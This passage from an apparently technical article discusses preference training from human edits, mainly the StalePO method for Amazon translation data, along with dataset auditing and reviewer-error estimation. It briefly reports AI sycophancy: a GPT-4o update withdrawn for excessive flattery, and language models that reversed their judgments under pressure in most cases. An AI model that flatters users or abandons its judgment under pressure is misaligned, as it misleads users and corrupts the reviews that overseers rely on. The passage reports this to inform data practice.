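The models' immediate ratings were almost the same, so they couldn't have shown which model gave better advice. Reviewers who approve a letter before it is sent have the same problem, because they can't yet see the outcome. When the outcome soon becomes known, for example because the customer complains, developers can wait for it before they treat the approved letter as a good example.

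Users may also approve a response because it flatters or agrees with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's dialogue data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

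### Edits of an older model's output

When developers replace a model, the corrections they have collected are still of the old model's output. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, for Amazon's translation service, but their translators' edits were of an older system's output. The new model's translations were already better than the edited ones in most respects. The edits were still useful because they followed the company's style guide more closely.

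Translators who are paid to fix a draft have little reason to replace acceptable wording, so their edited versions stay close to the draft. In the English–Hindi data, the edited version differed from the old system's draft by an average of 0.43 word changes per word, and from the new model's translation by 0.52. It was closer to the old draft in 55% of cases, closer to the new model's translation in 24%, and equally close to both in the rest.

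DPO can lower its loss by making the edited version more likely even when the new model would have written something better. StalePO changes the loss in three ways to address this problem.

**A downward push.** The first part comes from APO-Down, an existing method by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. Writing r for DPO's implicit reward, its loss is

loss = σ( r(chosen) ) − σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

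The second term lowers the loss as the gap widens, as in DPO, while the first raises the loss as the chosen response's reward rises. If the rewards are 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, the gap is 2 and the loss is −0.15. If they are −1 and −3, the gap is still 2 but the loss is −0.61. DPO would give both cases the same loss, 0.127. APO-Down therefore favours lowering the rewards of both responses, with the rejected one's falling further. This deliberately produces the likelihood displacement that other methods try to prevent, on the assumption that the new model can produce better translations.

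**An anchor.** Nothing in that loss says where the lost probability should go. Before training, the researchers therefore sample the new model's own translation of each source text. StalePO adds a penalty if that translation becomes less likely:

λ · max( 0, log[ π_ref(own translation) / π(own translation) ] )

A fall of 2 in log-probability adds 2λ to the loss, while a rise adds nothing. The preference part of the loss starts at 0 and can't go below −1, so with λ at 1, the value used in the main experiment, training can't lower the total loss by letting the log-probability of these translations fall by more than 1 on average.

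**A penalty at each token.** A response's total log-probability can hide changes that cancel, such as a rise of 3 at one token and a fall of 3 at another. StalePO therefore replaces r for both responses with

β · ( log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + α · D )

where D adds up, over every position in the response, the KL divergence of the reference policy's next-token distribution from the trained policy's. A divergence can't be negative, so changes at different positions can't cancel. Because training mostly pushes both scores down and D raises them, the policy has a reason to disturb each distribution as little as possible.

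The English–Hindi experiment used about 24,000 edits. A language model had selected them for changes the company wanted, mainly more conversational vocabulary, simpler sentences and consistent punctuation. The test set contained 5,000 short text segments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each translation passed seven checks: legality, markup, terminology, local conventions, style, accuracy and fluency. The table shows changes from the untrained model in percentage points.

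| Training | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on edited versions | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| DPO with token penalty | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| DPO with anchor | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| APO-Down | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| APO-Down with anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
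| StalePO, human judges | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

Professional translators judged 2,000 of the segments for the last row. Their overall result is close to the automatic judge's, so it is unlikely that StalePO merely suited that judge.

APO-Down with the anchor alone achieved half of the full gain, so Dhaipule and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe all three parts as jointly necessary. The anchor does seem essential to the downward push, since removing it from StalePO left the results near those of the untrained model.

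The fall in accuracy matters more than the total suggests, because the total counts a mistranslation and a breach of the style guide equally. The trained model simplified text it should have left alone, and human judges traced most of the loss to minor passages left untranslated. The selection of training data may have contributed, since it favoured edits that simplified the text. On English–Turkish, where the researchers used 10,000 unselected edits, StalePO raised accuracy by 1.0 point and the share passing all checks by 4.6 points, while DPO lowered that share by 0.2 points. No human judges checked the Turkish results.

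Each result comes from a single training run. Company policy kept the actual pass rates secret, so a gain of 14.9 points could mean a rise from about 20% to 35% or from about 80% to 95%. The researchers also didn't test the obvious alternative of collecting a smaller set of new edits on the new model's output.

StalePO is suitable only when the old edits are better than the new model's responses in some respects and worse in others. The new model has nothing left to learn from edits that are worse in every respect. When the edits are better in every respect, Dhaipule and colleagues recommend methods that imitate them. Developers can find out which case applies by having reviewers compare a sample of old edited versions with the new model's responses to the same prompts, without telling them which is which.

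### Edits that follow a rule

Reviewers' past decisions can mislead the training when the guidelines change. Suppose a company requires formal greetings until the end of March and first names from April. If the dataset has 600 edits that made greetings formal and 400 that made them informal, 60% of the preference pairs favour the old rule. Adding more data from before April would make the model worse. Developers can remove the outdated edits, or include the rule that applied at the time in each prompt so that the model learns to follow whichever rule it is given.

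Some edits depend on facts that the model never saw. Suppose the model drafts 1,000 letters without a legal disclaimer. Reviewers approve 900 and add the disclaimer to the other 100 because those customers have started a dispute, which the prompts don't mention. Only edited drafts produce preference pairs, so DPO trains on 100 pairs that favor the disclaimer and none that favor leaving it out. The model will tend to learn to add the disclaimer to every letter, although reviewers approved 90% of the letters without it.

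Adding the dispute to the prompt removes the cause of the problem. If developers can't do that, they can leave out those 100 pairs or include the 900 approved letters through a supervised term or KTO. The same applies to any change that reviewers make only when needed, such as adding a warning or softening a refusal.

A model trained on one user's edits can learn that user's habits, but learning general preferences requires edits from many people. Misra and colleagues point out that a model's users may also differ from the people whose edits trained it. An edit that improves text for one department may be a mistake for another. The edited text alone rarely shows whether a reviewer was correcting a fault, applying a house rule or protecting the company.

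### Checking a correction dataset

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to fix, because the missing information is hard to recover. The table lists what the software can record with each decision.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Reason for review and its probability | Weighting decisions to represent all outputs |
| Full prompt and any other facts the reviewer saw | Finding edits that the model couldn't have anticipated |
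| Model version | Separating edits of old and current output |
| Date and guideline version | Removing or marking outdated edits |
| Reviewer | Comparing standards and building separate test sets |
| Reason for an edit or rejection | Separating faults from house style and legal caution |
| Later outcome, if known | Finding approved outputs that turned out badly |

A short menu of reasons is probably enough, since reviewers who have to write an explanation every time may stop making small corrections.

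Reviewers should check a random sample that the software draws from all the model's outputs, including kinds that normally go out unreviewed. To estimate a fault rate of about 6% to within 2 percentage points, they need roughly 540 outputs. If they check 300 and find no faults, the true rate is probably below 1%. These estimates include only faults that reviewers notice.

Developers can estimate how many faulty outputs reviewers miss by having two people review the same set. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 faulty outputs, the second finds 35, and 28 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 28 of the first's 40, or 70%. If that rate holds for all faulty outputs, there are 35 / 0.7 = 50 of them. Together the reviewers found 47, so both missed about three. The true number missed is probably higher, because an error that looks right to one person is likely to look right to another.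 Developers can test for this by planting errors in some outputs and checking whether both reviewers miss the same ones.

The second reviewer, whether a person or a language model, shouldn't see the first one's decision. Wu had language models choose between two responses, then explicitly pressured them to switch. Across 13 models, the median model reversed its choice 91% of the time.

Developers can't rely on the usual accuracy figures to reveal bad labels. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data at random, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. It took swaps of 16% to halve the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses, and 33% for a larger model. Errors on close decisions did the most damage. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest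 gaps left it mostly intact. Developers therefore have reason to send close decisions for a second review, in addition to the random subset they use for measurement.

If developers split a dataset at random, the training and test sets contain edits by the same people, under the same rules and often of the same model's output. A model that has learned one reviewer's habits will then score well. Holding out the most recent weeks shows whether what the model learned still applies. Dhaipule and colleagues tested on data from a different period than their training data. Holding out all the decisions of some reviewers shows whether what the model learned extends to other people. A model that does well on the random split but badly with new reviewers has probably learned personal habits. If it does badly only on recent data, the guidelines or the requests may have changed.

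A test should also assess the model's new responses directly instead of measuring how closely they match old edits. In the English–Hindi experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised the score on BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the edited version, from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4. Developers choosing by BLEU would have rejected the StalePO model, even though its translations passed the most checks.
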